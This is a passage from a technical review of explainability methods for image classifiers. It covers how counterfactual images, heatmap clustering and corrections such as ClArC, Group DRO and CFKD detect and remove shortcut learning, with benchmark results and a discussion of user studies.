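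CLEAR could have a similar problem, because it weakens the classifier's influence where the classifier conflicts with the generator. *Correlation difference*, a common measure, checks whether properties change together as they do in the training data, so a method can even score well by repeating the correlations that the developer wants to question.

### Testing a generator with a planted shortcut

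A planted shortcut can reveal both problems if there is a control like the balanced networks in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment. An experimenter can add a small tag to some smiling and some unsmiling portraits, then train one classifier on a selection in which the tag usually goes with a smile and another on a balanced selection. After checking that only the first classifier relies on the tag, the experimenter can make counterfactuals for both with the same generator and measure how much of each edit falls on the tag.

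| Tag changes for the biased classifier | Tag changes for the balanced classifier | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The method finds the shortcut |
| Yes | Yes | The generator changes the tag regardless of the classifier |
| No | No | The method hides the shortcut |

The developer should run the test twice, once with a generator trained on balanced images and once with a generator trained on the biased selection. If the results differ, the generator's training data caused the difference. Bender and colleagues' planted tag tests whether a method finds a shortcut that exists. Their comparison has no balanced classifier, so it can't show whether a method also reports shortcuts that don't exist.

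The tissue images are an extreme case because, in the training selection, all malignant samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another. A generator trained only on these images would have no examples of malignant tissue with the second hospital's colours, so it would tend to change the tissue and the colours together. Zeid and Bender used a generator pretrained on a wider range of tissue images. When they used its counterfactuals as training data to correct the classifier, the classifier improved about twice as much as with the next best method. They attribute this to the generator's more varied training.

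### What a valid counterfactual proves

A valid counterfactual is an altered version of an image that the classifier puts in a different class from the original, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier on both. This proves that the differences between the two images, taken together, are enough to change the output for the original image. To find out which differences matter, the developer has to undo them one at a time.

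A result from one image may not hold for others. One portrait whose class changes with the tag shows that the classifier can rely on the tag, but not how often it does. A failed search shows even less, since ACE changed the class of only 3.4% of the pictures of squares even though the network depended on something as simple as the background.

A counterfactual also shows only what the classifier responds to, and proves nothing about the disease or object in the picture. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* shows a brain scan with a tumour that the classifier had missed, and a small change that makes the classifier detect one. The change doesn't show how a tumour grows or what a sicker patient's scan would look like. Similarly, pasting one hospital's marker onto an X-ray may raise the score for pneumonia, but it has no effect on whether the patient has pneumonia.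 Even a realistic counterfactual from an accurate classifier can only suggest what to look for in patients, and the suggestion must be tested with data from patients.

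## Finding recurring errors and correcting the classifier

A counterfactual image can show that a classifier relied on a shortcut, such as a tag, in one picture. Before repairing the classifier, a developer needs to know which other pictures, if any, have the same problem. Reading explanations one at a time is slow, and most pictures may not contain the shortcut, so several methods look for patterns across a whole dataset. These patterns also matter for the repair, because most correction methods need labels marking which training images contain the shortcut.

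### Clustering heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue padding beside the aeroplanes with *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which sorts images by the similarity of their heatmaps:

1. An attribution method, usually LRP or CRP, computes a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. The program shrinks each heatmap by adding up the weights within coarse cells, so that a shift of a few pixels matters less.
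3. It links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. A link between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ has the strength $s_{ij}=\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, and pairs without a link have strength 0.
4. It computes the matrix $L=I-D^{-1}S$, where $S$ holds the strengths and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the sum of each row of $S$. It then finds the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues.
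5. Each image has one entry in each of these eigenvectors. The entries serve as its coordinates, and images with similar coordinates form a cluster.

Suppose the heatmaps of horse photographs fall into two sets, one bright on the tag and one bright on the horse. If links connect all the images within each set and no link joins the two sets, exactly two eigenvalues are zero, and all images in a set have the same coordinates. In real data a few weak links join the sets, so the second eigenvalue is small instead of zero. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added a step that draws the coordinates as a two-dimensional map, using the standard programs t-SNE or UMAP, so that a developer can circle the clusters by eye.

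A cluster of heatmaps only suggests an error, since similar pictures can produce similar heatmaps. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, heatmaps gave a lot of weight to a watermark even when it was not useful to the network, and SpRAy could well have put those pictures in their own cluster. Clustering the raw pictures too provides a useful comparison. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with recordings of Atari games, and the heatmaps separated the phases of play more clearly than the frames did. Editing the pictures and checking whether the output changes gives stronger confirmation, as when changing the padding altered the network's output for aeroplanes.

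Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy finds small groups. In their pictures of squares, 20 of the 1,000 images went against the link between background brightness and class. SpRAy marked 21 images as exceptions, 19 of them correctly. For portraits with a bold or faint watermark, it marked 42 images, 13 of them correctly. When the task was to classify blond hair and the shortcut was gender, they obtained no usable labels.

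Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender circled the clusters by hand after trying many settings. The choice of layer mattered most. Sensible-looking heatmaps didn't reliably give good clusters, and some ugly ones worked very well. Delzer and Bender also knew which shortcut they were looking for and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced their labels.

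Some of SpRAy's failures may have revealed further shortcuts that nobody had planted. In one set of tissue images, it grouped pictures by a black bar that happened to appear only in the healthy class, instead of by the hospital's colours. In the portraits, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels to check whether these features were shortcuts.

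### Running other classifiers on the same edit

Another way to find out what many counterfactual images have in common is to run other classifiers on them. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, first edit a picture until the output of a base classifier $f_b$ falls by about 0.6. They then run a second classifier $f_1$, trained to recognise some other property, on the pictures before and after the edit. The *relative change* is

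$$\frac{f_1(x')-f_1(x)}{f_b(x')-f_b(x)},$$

where $x'$ is the edited picture and $x$ is the original after passing through the same generator. A value of 1 means that both outputs fell equally, 0 means that the second didn't react, and a negative value means that it rose.

To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues planted a fault in a "smiling" classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to its output. On their example portrait, the relative change of "arched eyebrows" rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed in the counterfactual. If the eyebrow output changed by 0.97 for each unit of change in the combined output, it contributed $0.3\times0.97$, or about 29%, of that change and the smile output contributed the rest, so the relative change does not directly measure how strongly the classifier relies on eyebrows.

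They also averaged the relative change over 400 portraits per class for classifiers of facial attributes. Edits for "male" barely affected "big nose", and vice versa, although the two often go together in the training labels, whereas the classifiers for "pointy nose" and "smiling" reacted strongly to the same edits even though those labels hardly correlate. Correlations in the training data would therefore have been a poor guide to what the classifiers use.

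There are two reasons to be careful with the second result. First, these classifiers differ only in the weights of their last layer, so they share all their features, and an edit that disturbs one feature can change several outputs at once. Second, the generator may change the nose and mouth together, just as it may add a beard when it darkens someone's hair. A developer can reduce the first problem by using second classifiers trained separately on other data. Comparing two base classifiers with the same generator helps with the second problem, because the generator's linked changes then affect both.

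### Reviews by experts

In medicine, it is often hard to say what an edit changed and whether a doctor would accept it as evidence. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, generated counterfactual images for five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes, and asked dermatologists to describe the differences. The classifiers include both academic and commercial consumer ones, according to Stanford HAI, an institute that one of the study's senior authors belongs to. The dermatologists found that the classifiers used some signs that dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but also undesirable ones, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

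In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers for outer-eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. Google Research lists one that predicts a patient's race from an X-ray. They trained a StylEx generator for each classifier to isolate visual attributes, which a panel then reviewed. The panel included social scientists as well as doctors because an attribute may reflect a patient's circumstances rather than a disease. It found attributes that correlate with demographic information and with diseases elsewhere in the body.

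The reviewers' agreement confirms what people see in an edit, but not which of the visible changes affected the classifier. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review of the field, notes that Lang and colleagues' method is not designed to infer causes. To test a finding such as colour balance, a developer can change the colour balance of a few hundred ordinary photographs and run the classifier again.

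### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

A language model can do some of this work if it has access to the classifier and to tools for making pictures. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, SAIA, which needs only scores from the classifier. The agent looks at the pictures with the highest scores, proposes a property they share, and writes small programs that generate or edit pictures to test the proposal.

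When the agent reaches a conclusion, a second language model writes two sets of prompts for an image generator. Both sets describe the target object, but only one includes the suspected property. If the classifier's average scores for the two sets are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again. When testing a teddy bear classifier, the agent first concluded that educational settings raised the score. Several of the highest-scoring pictures showed a child playing with the bear, so the agent revised its hypothesis. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and the limit was ten.

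Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with 18 types of known faults. Each model combines an object detector with a detector for some condition, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the score when the condition is missing. The agent described the faults better after further rounds of reflection, and better than versions without reflection. It also examined two widely used networks and found that CLIP recognised teachers by their classrooms and that a YOLOv8 detector for autonomous driving relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

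The planted faults work like a switch, so they are probably easier to find than a shortcut that a network has mixed with valid evidence. In the confirmation for CLIP and YOLOv8, a prompt that mentions a crosswalk may also produce pedestrians who are larger or better lit, and the average score can't separate these effects. A better test would be to paint the crosswalk out of a street photograph and leave the pedestrian untouched. Whether a finding is a fault depends on the task. A classifier may need a classroom to recognize a teacher, because teachers may look like anyone else outside one, but a car must detect pedestrians wherever they cross.

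### Cleaning the data or forbidding a region

The most direct correction is to remove the shortcut from the pictures and train again, as the Oregon State team did with the printed characters on chest X-rays. This suits a feature with a clear outline but is much harder with a hospital's colours. Removal can also leave a trace that becomes a new shortcut, such as a blurred corner that appears only on horse photographs. Making the same edit in every picture, whether or not it contains the feature, avoids this. A developer can also collect pictures in which the shortcut and the class don't appear together, such as horses without tags, if any exist.

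If removing the feature isn't practical, a penalty during training can discourage the network from using it. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, a method from 2017, someone marks the forbidden region of each training image, and training minimises

$$-\log p_y+\lambda\sum_i m_i\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k\log p_k\Big)^2,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for the pixels in the forbidden region and 0 elsewhere. A large $\lambda$ makes the gradients there small. Like a gradient heatmap, the penalty misses the tag if the output is saturated. The method is also useless when the shortcut and the valid evidence lie in the same place, like the colour and the shape of cells. Delzer and Bender describe it but did not include it in their comparison.

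### Suppressing a concept direction

The *class artifact compensation* methods (ClArC) work on the network's internal features instead of the image's pixels. They first need a direction $v$ that represents the shortcut in feature space. The linear classifier used by TCAV can supply one, but noise in the features may distort it. A more robust choice is the difference between the average features of images with the shortcut and those of images without it. All of these images should belong to one class, because otherwise the direction will partly represent the difference between classes, such as horses and cars.

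*Projective ClArC* (P-ClArC) inserts a step into the network that gives every image the same amount of the shortcut. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and $z$ the average features of images without the shortcut, it replaces the features $a$ by

$$h(a)=a-(v\cdot a-v\cdot z)\,v.$$

If $v=(0.6, 0.8)$, $a=(3,1)$ and $z=(1,0)$, then $v\cdot a=2.6$ and $v\cdot z=0.6$, so $h(a)=(3,1)-2\,(0.6,0.8)=(1.8,-0.6)$. Its value in the direction $v$ is 0.6, the same as for an average image without the shortcut. A variant called A-ClArC uses the average of the images *with* the shortcut, so every image appears to have a tag. The network then needs further training, because it would otherwise classify every image as a horse.

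The projection affects all images and all classes. If the direction for the tag also carries information about a horse's legs, some of that information disappears. This is a real risk, because Achtibat and colleagues found one channel for both watermarks and a puma's whiskers.

*Right Reason ClArC* (RR-ClArC) changes the network's weights instead. It adds the penalty

$$\lambda\big(\nabla_a[m\cdot g(a)]\cdot v\big)^2$$

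to the training loss, where $g(a)$ lists the class scores computed from the features and $m$ gives each class a weight. This is essentially the square of TCAV's sensitivity. Setting the weight of "puma" to zero leaves that class alone. Like the pixel penalty, it restricts only the response to small changes.

### Balancing the groups

Two other corrections use no explanations, except perhaps to obtain the group labels. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) assumes that the network has learned to detect horses as well as tags, and only the last layer gives the tag too much weight. It keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains the last one on a set with equally many images from every group. The smallest group limits the size of this set. In the 1,000-image example, 8 horses without tags remain after the validation images are set aside, so the balanced set has 32 images, 8 from each of the four groups.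 DFR's developers recommend using images that the network has not yet seen.

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO) uses all the training images but concentrates on the group with the highest loss. If $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, it looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta).$$

In practice, group DRO updates the network on all groups at once and gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high. It can also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ images, because networks generalise worse from small groups. With $C=1$, this adds 0.05 for 392 tagged horses and 0.35 for 8 untagged ones. If the network memorises the 8 untagged images, their training loss falls almost to zero and the method has nothing left to correct. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as penalising large network weights or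 stopping training early. It also needs a group label for every training and validation image.

### Adding labelled counterfactuals

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) creates the missing pictures by generating counterfactual images for the training data and having a teacher, normally a human expert, label them. Suppose a counterfactual erases the tag from a picture of a horse, and the classifier now labels it a car. The teacher still sees a horse, so CFKD adds the picture to the training data as a horse without a tag. If the counterfactual really looks like a car, the teacher's label matches the classifier's, and CFKD discards the picture. The classifier then trains on the enlarged dataset.

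CFKD needs no group labels and can work even when the data contain no untagged horses. The other methods in the comparison below can't, because they need examples from the missing groups or a class that appears both with and without the shortcut. But CFKD needs a generator that can change the shortcut and a teacher who isn't misled by it. Its progress can be measured without group labels using *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed.

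### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender applied five of these corrections to the same faulty ResNet-18 networks. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Class to recognise | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Smile on a portrait | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in tissue | Colours typical of a hospital |
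| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets each come in two versions of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the groups make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the images, as in the example with the horses. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut appears in half the images of one class and almost none of the other, which leaves one small group. Every small group has 8 training and 2 validation images. Follicles is a real collection of 1,507 images with a natural shortcut, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

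The table gives average and worst-group accuracy on test images, in percent. The four methods that need group labels received the true labels. The last row is the unweighted mean of the rows above it.

| Dataset | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
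| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
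| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
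| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases. Its lead in worst group accuracy is much less secure, because without the symmetric squares, RR-ClArC's mean would be 61.4% and CFKD's 60.3%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst group accuracy. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the reason, because judging the counterfactuals would have required a pathologist's knowledge.

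DFR gained little on most of the small datasets. The networks had usually memorised the 32 balanced images already, so there was almost no loss to learn from. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR raised average group accuracy by about 10 points.

When SpRAy supplied the group labels, the results were mostly lower. Delzer and Bender could test only five cases because SpRAy's labels were too poor for the other four. CFKD uses no group labels, so its column repeats the earlier results.

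| Dataset | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
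| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

RR-ClArC's performance dropped most when SpRAy's labels replaced the true ones, and on Follicles the method left the network worse than before. But on the symmetric squares it did better with SpRAy's slightly imperfect labels than with the true ones. Label quality can't explain that improvement, so differences of several points in these tables may be due to chance.

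### How far to trust CFKD's lead

Bender helped develop both CFKD and SCE, the method that generated CFKD's counterfactuals, and Delzer co-authored a 2025 paper on CFKD. More importantly, the teacher in this comparison was a network trained on a balanced version of each dataset, rather than a person, so CFKD indirectly used information from images that the other methods never saw. The teacher also judged four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images. This would take a human expert many hours, whereas the competing methods need one yes-or-no label per image.

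The conditions also put DFR and Group DRO at a disadvantage. DFR had no unseen images, and Group DRO normally trains a network from the start instead of correcting one that is already trained.

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) provides further results for CFKD, though Bender is again an author. On the pictures of squares, CFKD closed 88.8% of the gap between the original average group accuracy and 100% when it used SCE's counterfactuals, 8.8% with FastDiME's, and none with DiME's or ACE's. The success of CFKD thus depends heavily on the generator. The figure for SCE is exactly what Delzer and Bender's accuracies imply, so it is probably the same result, not a repeat of the experiment.

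Bender and Morik's own generator closed 76% or 83% of the gap, depending on the version, and made about 64 counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE. At these speeds, 4,000 counterfactuals would take about a minute with their generator and more than two days with SCE. But for the squares, the generator used a network trained to output the brightness of the background, so the shortcut already had its own direction. A developer looking for an unknown fault would not have such a network.

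Evidence from outside the Berlin group is easier to find for Group DRO, and is more favourable than the comparison suggests. Cohen and colleagues examined networks that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds and can use the background as a shortcut. On test images chosen to go against the shortcut, the standard network had an AUC of 0.69, and one trained with Group DRO had an AUC of 0.92. The relative change of a classifier for water backgrounds fell from 0.35 to 0.25, so the reliance on the background may have weakened but not disappeared. *Just Train Twice*, which gives extra weight to misclassified training images and needs no group labels for the training set, did slightly worse than standard training, with an AUC of 0.65.

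Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers on two sets of chest X-rays. The shortcut was an added black dot in one set and medical devices such as pacemakers in the other. Group DRO did better than standard training in the small groups and about equally well in the large ones. The small groups had between 260 and 1,526 images, 70% of which were used for training. Group DRO thus seems to work well with hundreds of images per group, which is consistent with its weaker results with 8 images per group.

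For a developer, the choice depends mostly on which labels and how much expert time are available. Group DRO is a sensible first choice when each small group has hundreds of labelled images. When each has only a few, P-ClArC is worth trying early, since it took a minute or two to train and raised average group accuracy in every case that Delzer and Bender tested. CFKD is the most promising option when nobody can supply group labels but an expert has time to judge counterfactuals, though Delzer and Bender's results for it need to be replicated by researchers who did not help develop it.

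### Why two validation images are not enough

Most corrections have settings, such as the layer or the strength of the penalty, which developers choose using the validation set. In the 1,000-image example, this set contains only two horses without a tag and two cars with a tag, so classifying one of these four images differently changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points.

Suppose one corrected classifier is right about 90% of the images in each small group, and 20 others are right about 60%. All of them do equally well in the large groups. The good classifier gets all four images right with a probability of $0.9^4$, or 66%. Each poor one manages it with a probability of $0.6^4$, or 13%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 has a perfect score is

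$$1-(1-0.13)^{20}\approx94\%.$$

The developer will therefore usually see a poor classifier at the top of the list, alone or tied with the good one. Classifiers from the same search tend to make similar errors, which makes this somewhat less likely, but trying more settings makes it more likely.

This happened in the comparison. For asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC did best on the validation data with the projection after layer 1, but best on the test data with it after layer 6. For Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the chosen version of RR-ClArC reached 57.0%, although another of the 20 top candidates would have done about as well as the best one with true labels. Methods with few settings, such as Group DRO, are less exposed to this problem. CFKD avoids it by using feedback accuracy.

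The only real remedy is to use more validation images. If the true accuracy in a group is 80%, the standard error of the measurement is 28 percentage points with 2 images, 13 with 10 and 5 with 64. A developer can get from 2 to 10 by splitting the data five times so that each image is used for validation once, but this requires training every candidate five times. The developer can make the rest by cutting tags out of horse photographs and pasting them onto car photographs. A few real exceptions should stay in the set in case the network reacts to traces of the editing.

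### Checking the corrected classifier

The most convincing check of a corrected classifier uses images from a source that was not used for training, correction or choosing settings. For a pneumonia classifier, this means X-rays from another hospital, with enough sick and healthy patients to measure accuracy on both. If the shortcut is linked to the same class in the new images, the classifier can score well by still relying on it, so the developer should still calculate accuracy separately for images with and without the shortcut in each class.

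New explanations can show whether the classifier has stopped using the shortcut. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate detector for the shortcut and measured how much its output changed between each X-ray and its counterfactual. With Group DRO, the average change fell from 0.80 to 0.12 for the black dots and from 0.76 to 0.22 for the medical devices. The usual measures of a counterfactual's size and success were similar for both classifiers, so they would not have revealed the improvement. The result for medical devices is less precise because their detector had an AUC of only 0.82.

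A low value for one shortcut doesn't rule out reliance on others. Correcting the hospital's colours in Camelyon17, for example, could shift the network's reliance to the black bar. The developer should therefore repeat the search for clusters and look at new counterfactuals. After CFKD, these should come from a different generator. If the first generator couldn't change the black bar, the teacher never saw a counterfactual that exposed this shortcut, and feedback accuracy could be high even if the network relies on it.

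A correction can also lower accuracy on some groups of images. On the symmetric squares, Group DRO enabled the network to recognise about half of the images in the small groups, but the network became less accurate on the large ones. For Smiling, Group DRO raised average accuracy from 51.3% to 56.3% but lowered accuracy on the worst group from 7.3% to 4.8%. An average can hide such losses, so the developer should compare the accuracy on every group before and after the correction.

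Some loss of accuracy on ordinary test images is normal after correction, because the shortcut helped there. In the 1,000-image example, the classifier that uses only the tag scored 98%, while a corrected classifier that is right on 95% of every group scores 95%. If a share $q$ of future pictures breaks the link between tag and horse, the tag classifier will be right on a share $1-q$ of all future pictures. The corrected classifier is better when more than 5% of pictures are exceptions. A developer who expects fewer exceptions must decide how serious errors on them would be.

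## Whether explanations help people predict a classifier and find its faults

Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut they were looking for when they circled clusters of heatmaps by hand. Many other researchers who tested explanations also knew what to look for, because they had planted the faults themselves. Developers who inspect an unfamiliar network don't know this in advance, so to find out whether an explanation helps them, researchers have to give it to people who don't know the network's faults and measure how well they can find those faults or predict the network's output.

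Counterfactual explanations are rarely tested with people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 127 papers on such explanations. Only 36 of the papers included any evaluation with people, and about 7% compared competing methods. Most studies with people used tables of data instead of images.

### What a fair test needs

Participants should answer questions about the network, not about what the picture shows. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* warns that researchers often confuse the two. Suppose a network classifies 95% of pictures correctly and a person recognises 98% of them. That person can match the network's answers on at least 93% of the pictures by naming what they see, even if they know nothing about the network. Questions about partly covered pictures, or about pictures that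 the network gets wrong, are more informative. The Oregon State team also suggests asking people to predict the answers of several networks of different accuracy, which would separate their understanding of a network from their skill at classifying pictures.

A study should give some participants no explanation, because people can improve through practice alone. It should give another group a simple alternative, such as example pictures with the network's outputs, because there is little reason to compute an explanation that is no better than examples. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* that people often find real faults by looking at such examples. Twitter users, for instance, discovered that the site's image cropping favoured white people over people of colour.

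The researchers also need to know which features the network actually uses. A network may ignore a shortcut planted in its training data, so they have to edit the feature and confirm that the output changes. If the task is to find a fault, each participant should see only one kind of explanation, because people can't forget a fault they have already noticed. This design requires many participants. If half of them find the fault without an explanation and 70% find it with one, a study needs about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

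Participants recruited online may misunderstand the task or answer carelessly. Sixt and colleagues showed their participants three tutorial videos, excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test twice, and paid a bonus for each correct answer. They registered their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They estimate that repeating such a study with one explanation method and the example pictures would cost about £1,400.

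Participants lose concentration, so a study can use only a few pictures, and researchers may pick the ones on which their method works well. The Oregon State team recommends following small studies with larger ones, as in drug trials, and publishing the failures too. The team adds that computer science discourages large studies of existing methods because they don't present a new method.

### Predicting the response to partly covered pictures

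Shitole and colleagues ran a user study to compare structured attention graphs (SAGs), which show several sufficient regions of an image, with heatmaps. They randomly assigned 60 engineering students to see SAGs, I-GOS heatmaps or Grad-CAM heatmaps. For each of 10 ImageNet photographs, the students saw two versions with different parts covered and chose the one they thought VGGNet would be more likely to put in the original class. They answered first without an explanation and then again with one.

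With SAGs, the students got 8.6 of the 10 questions right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS, 5.3 for Grad-CAM and the 5 expected from guessing. The heatmap groups also had a second attempt at every question, so that can't explain the SAG group's higher score.

The narrow spread of the scores suggests that the students with heatmaps were not guessing. If every answer were a coin toss, the scores would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10\times0.5\times0.5}\approx1.58$, but it was 1.19 for I-GOS and 1.03 for Grad-CAM. This suggests that many students made the same choices and were wrong about the same photographs. The heatmaps may have misled them, or the students may have relied on what they found easiest to recognise.

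Students who saw heatmaps were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Students who saw structured attention graphs (SAGs) were more confident when they were right. That difference would help a developer decide which conclusions to check. However, SAGs took longer to read.

Part of the benefit came from the interface. When a student clicked on one of the two options, the program highlighted the parts of the SAG that shared patches with that option. Another 40 students used either the SAG without highlighting or only its roots with highlighting. Both groups scored significantly lower than the group with the full version, but the SAG without highlighting still beat both kinds of heatmap.

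The questions were also very close to what a SAG displays. A SAG shows partly covered pictures with the network's confidence in each, and the students had to compare its confidence in two such pictures. The exact combinations were new, but a student could often work out the answer from the SAG. In the invented horse photograph from earlier, the head and legs were enough for "horse", and so were the tag and meadow. Suppose one option shows the head, the legs and a piece of sky, and the other shows the head, the tag and the same piece of sky. Only the first option contains one of the SAG's roots, and a heatmap wouldn't show this.

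The study is good evidence that SAGs communicate how regions combine, and that a single heatmap doesn't. It doesn't test whether someone who has studied the SAG of one photograph can predict the network's output on another. It also lacks a comparison group that saw the same number of randomly covered pictures with the network's confidence on each, so it can't show whether the arrangement of a SAG matters or whether any set of measured examples would work as well. The evidence is limited to 10 photographs, no matter how many students answer questions about them.

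Predicting the output for new pictures is harder. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked people to do this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). LRP heatmaps improved participants' understanding of the network's behaviour but were of limited use for predicting its output, according to *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). Sixt and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2020 study, add that the participants' accuracy was low.

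### A planted tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues studied a different situation, in which a developer receives a finished network and doesn't know whether it relies on a shortcut. Their networks sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and dog photographs into ten breeds. In each training set, they added a shortcut to every image of one class. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

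They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. Let $\hat c(x)$ be the predicted class of a picture $x$ without the shortcut, $x^+$ the same picture with the shortcut added, and $j$ the class that the shortcut goes with. The *spurious score* is

$$\Pr\big[\hat c(x^+)=j \;\big|\; \hat c(x)\ne j\big],$$

the chance that adding the shortcut moves a picture into class $j$. They called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut.

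Three measures compare heatmaps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures:

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | The faulty network's heatmap of a picture with the shortcut, and an ideal heatmap that highlights only the shortcut | The method finds a shortcut that is in the picture |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and normal networks' heatmaps of a picture without the shortcut | The heatmap gives a developer no reason for suspicion |
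| False alarm | The faulty and normal networks' heatmaps of a picture with the shortcut | The shortcut may seem important even if the network ignores it |

The table below gives the values for hand X-rays. Its last column compares the *normal* network's heatmap with the ideal heatmap for the faulty network.

| Method | Known shortcut, tag | Known shortcut, blur | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag | Normal network against ideal, tag |
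|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they also tended to highlight it for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal heatmap slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether their network was faulty. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with their watermark.

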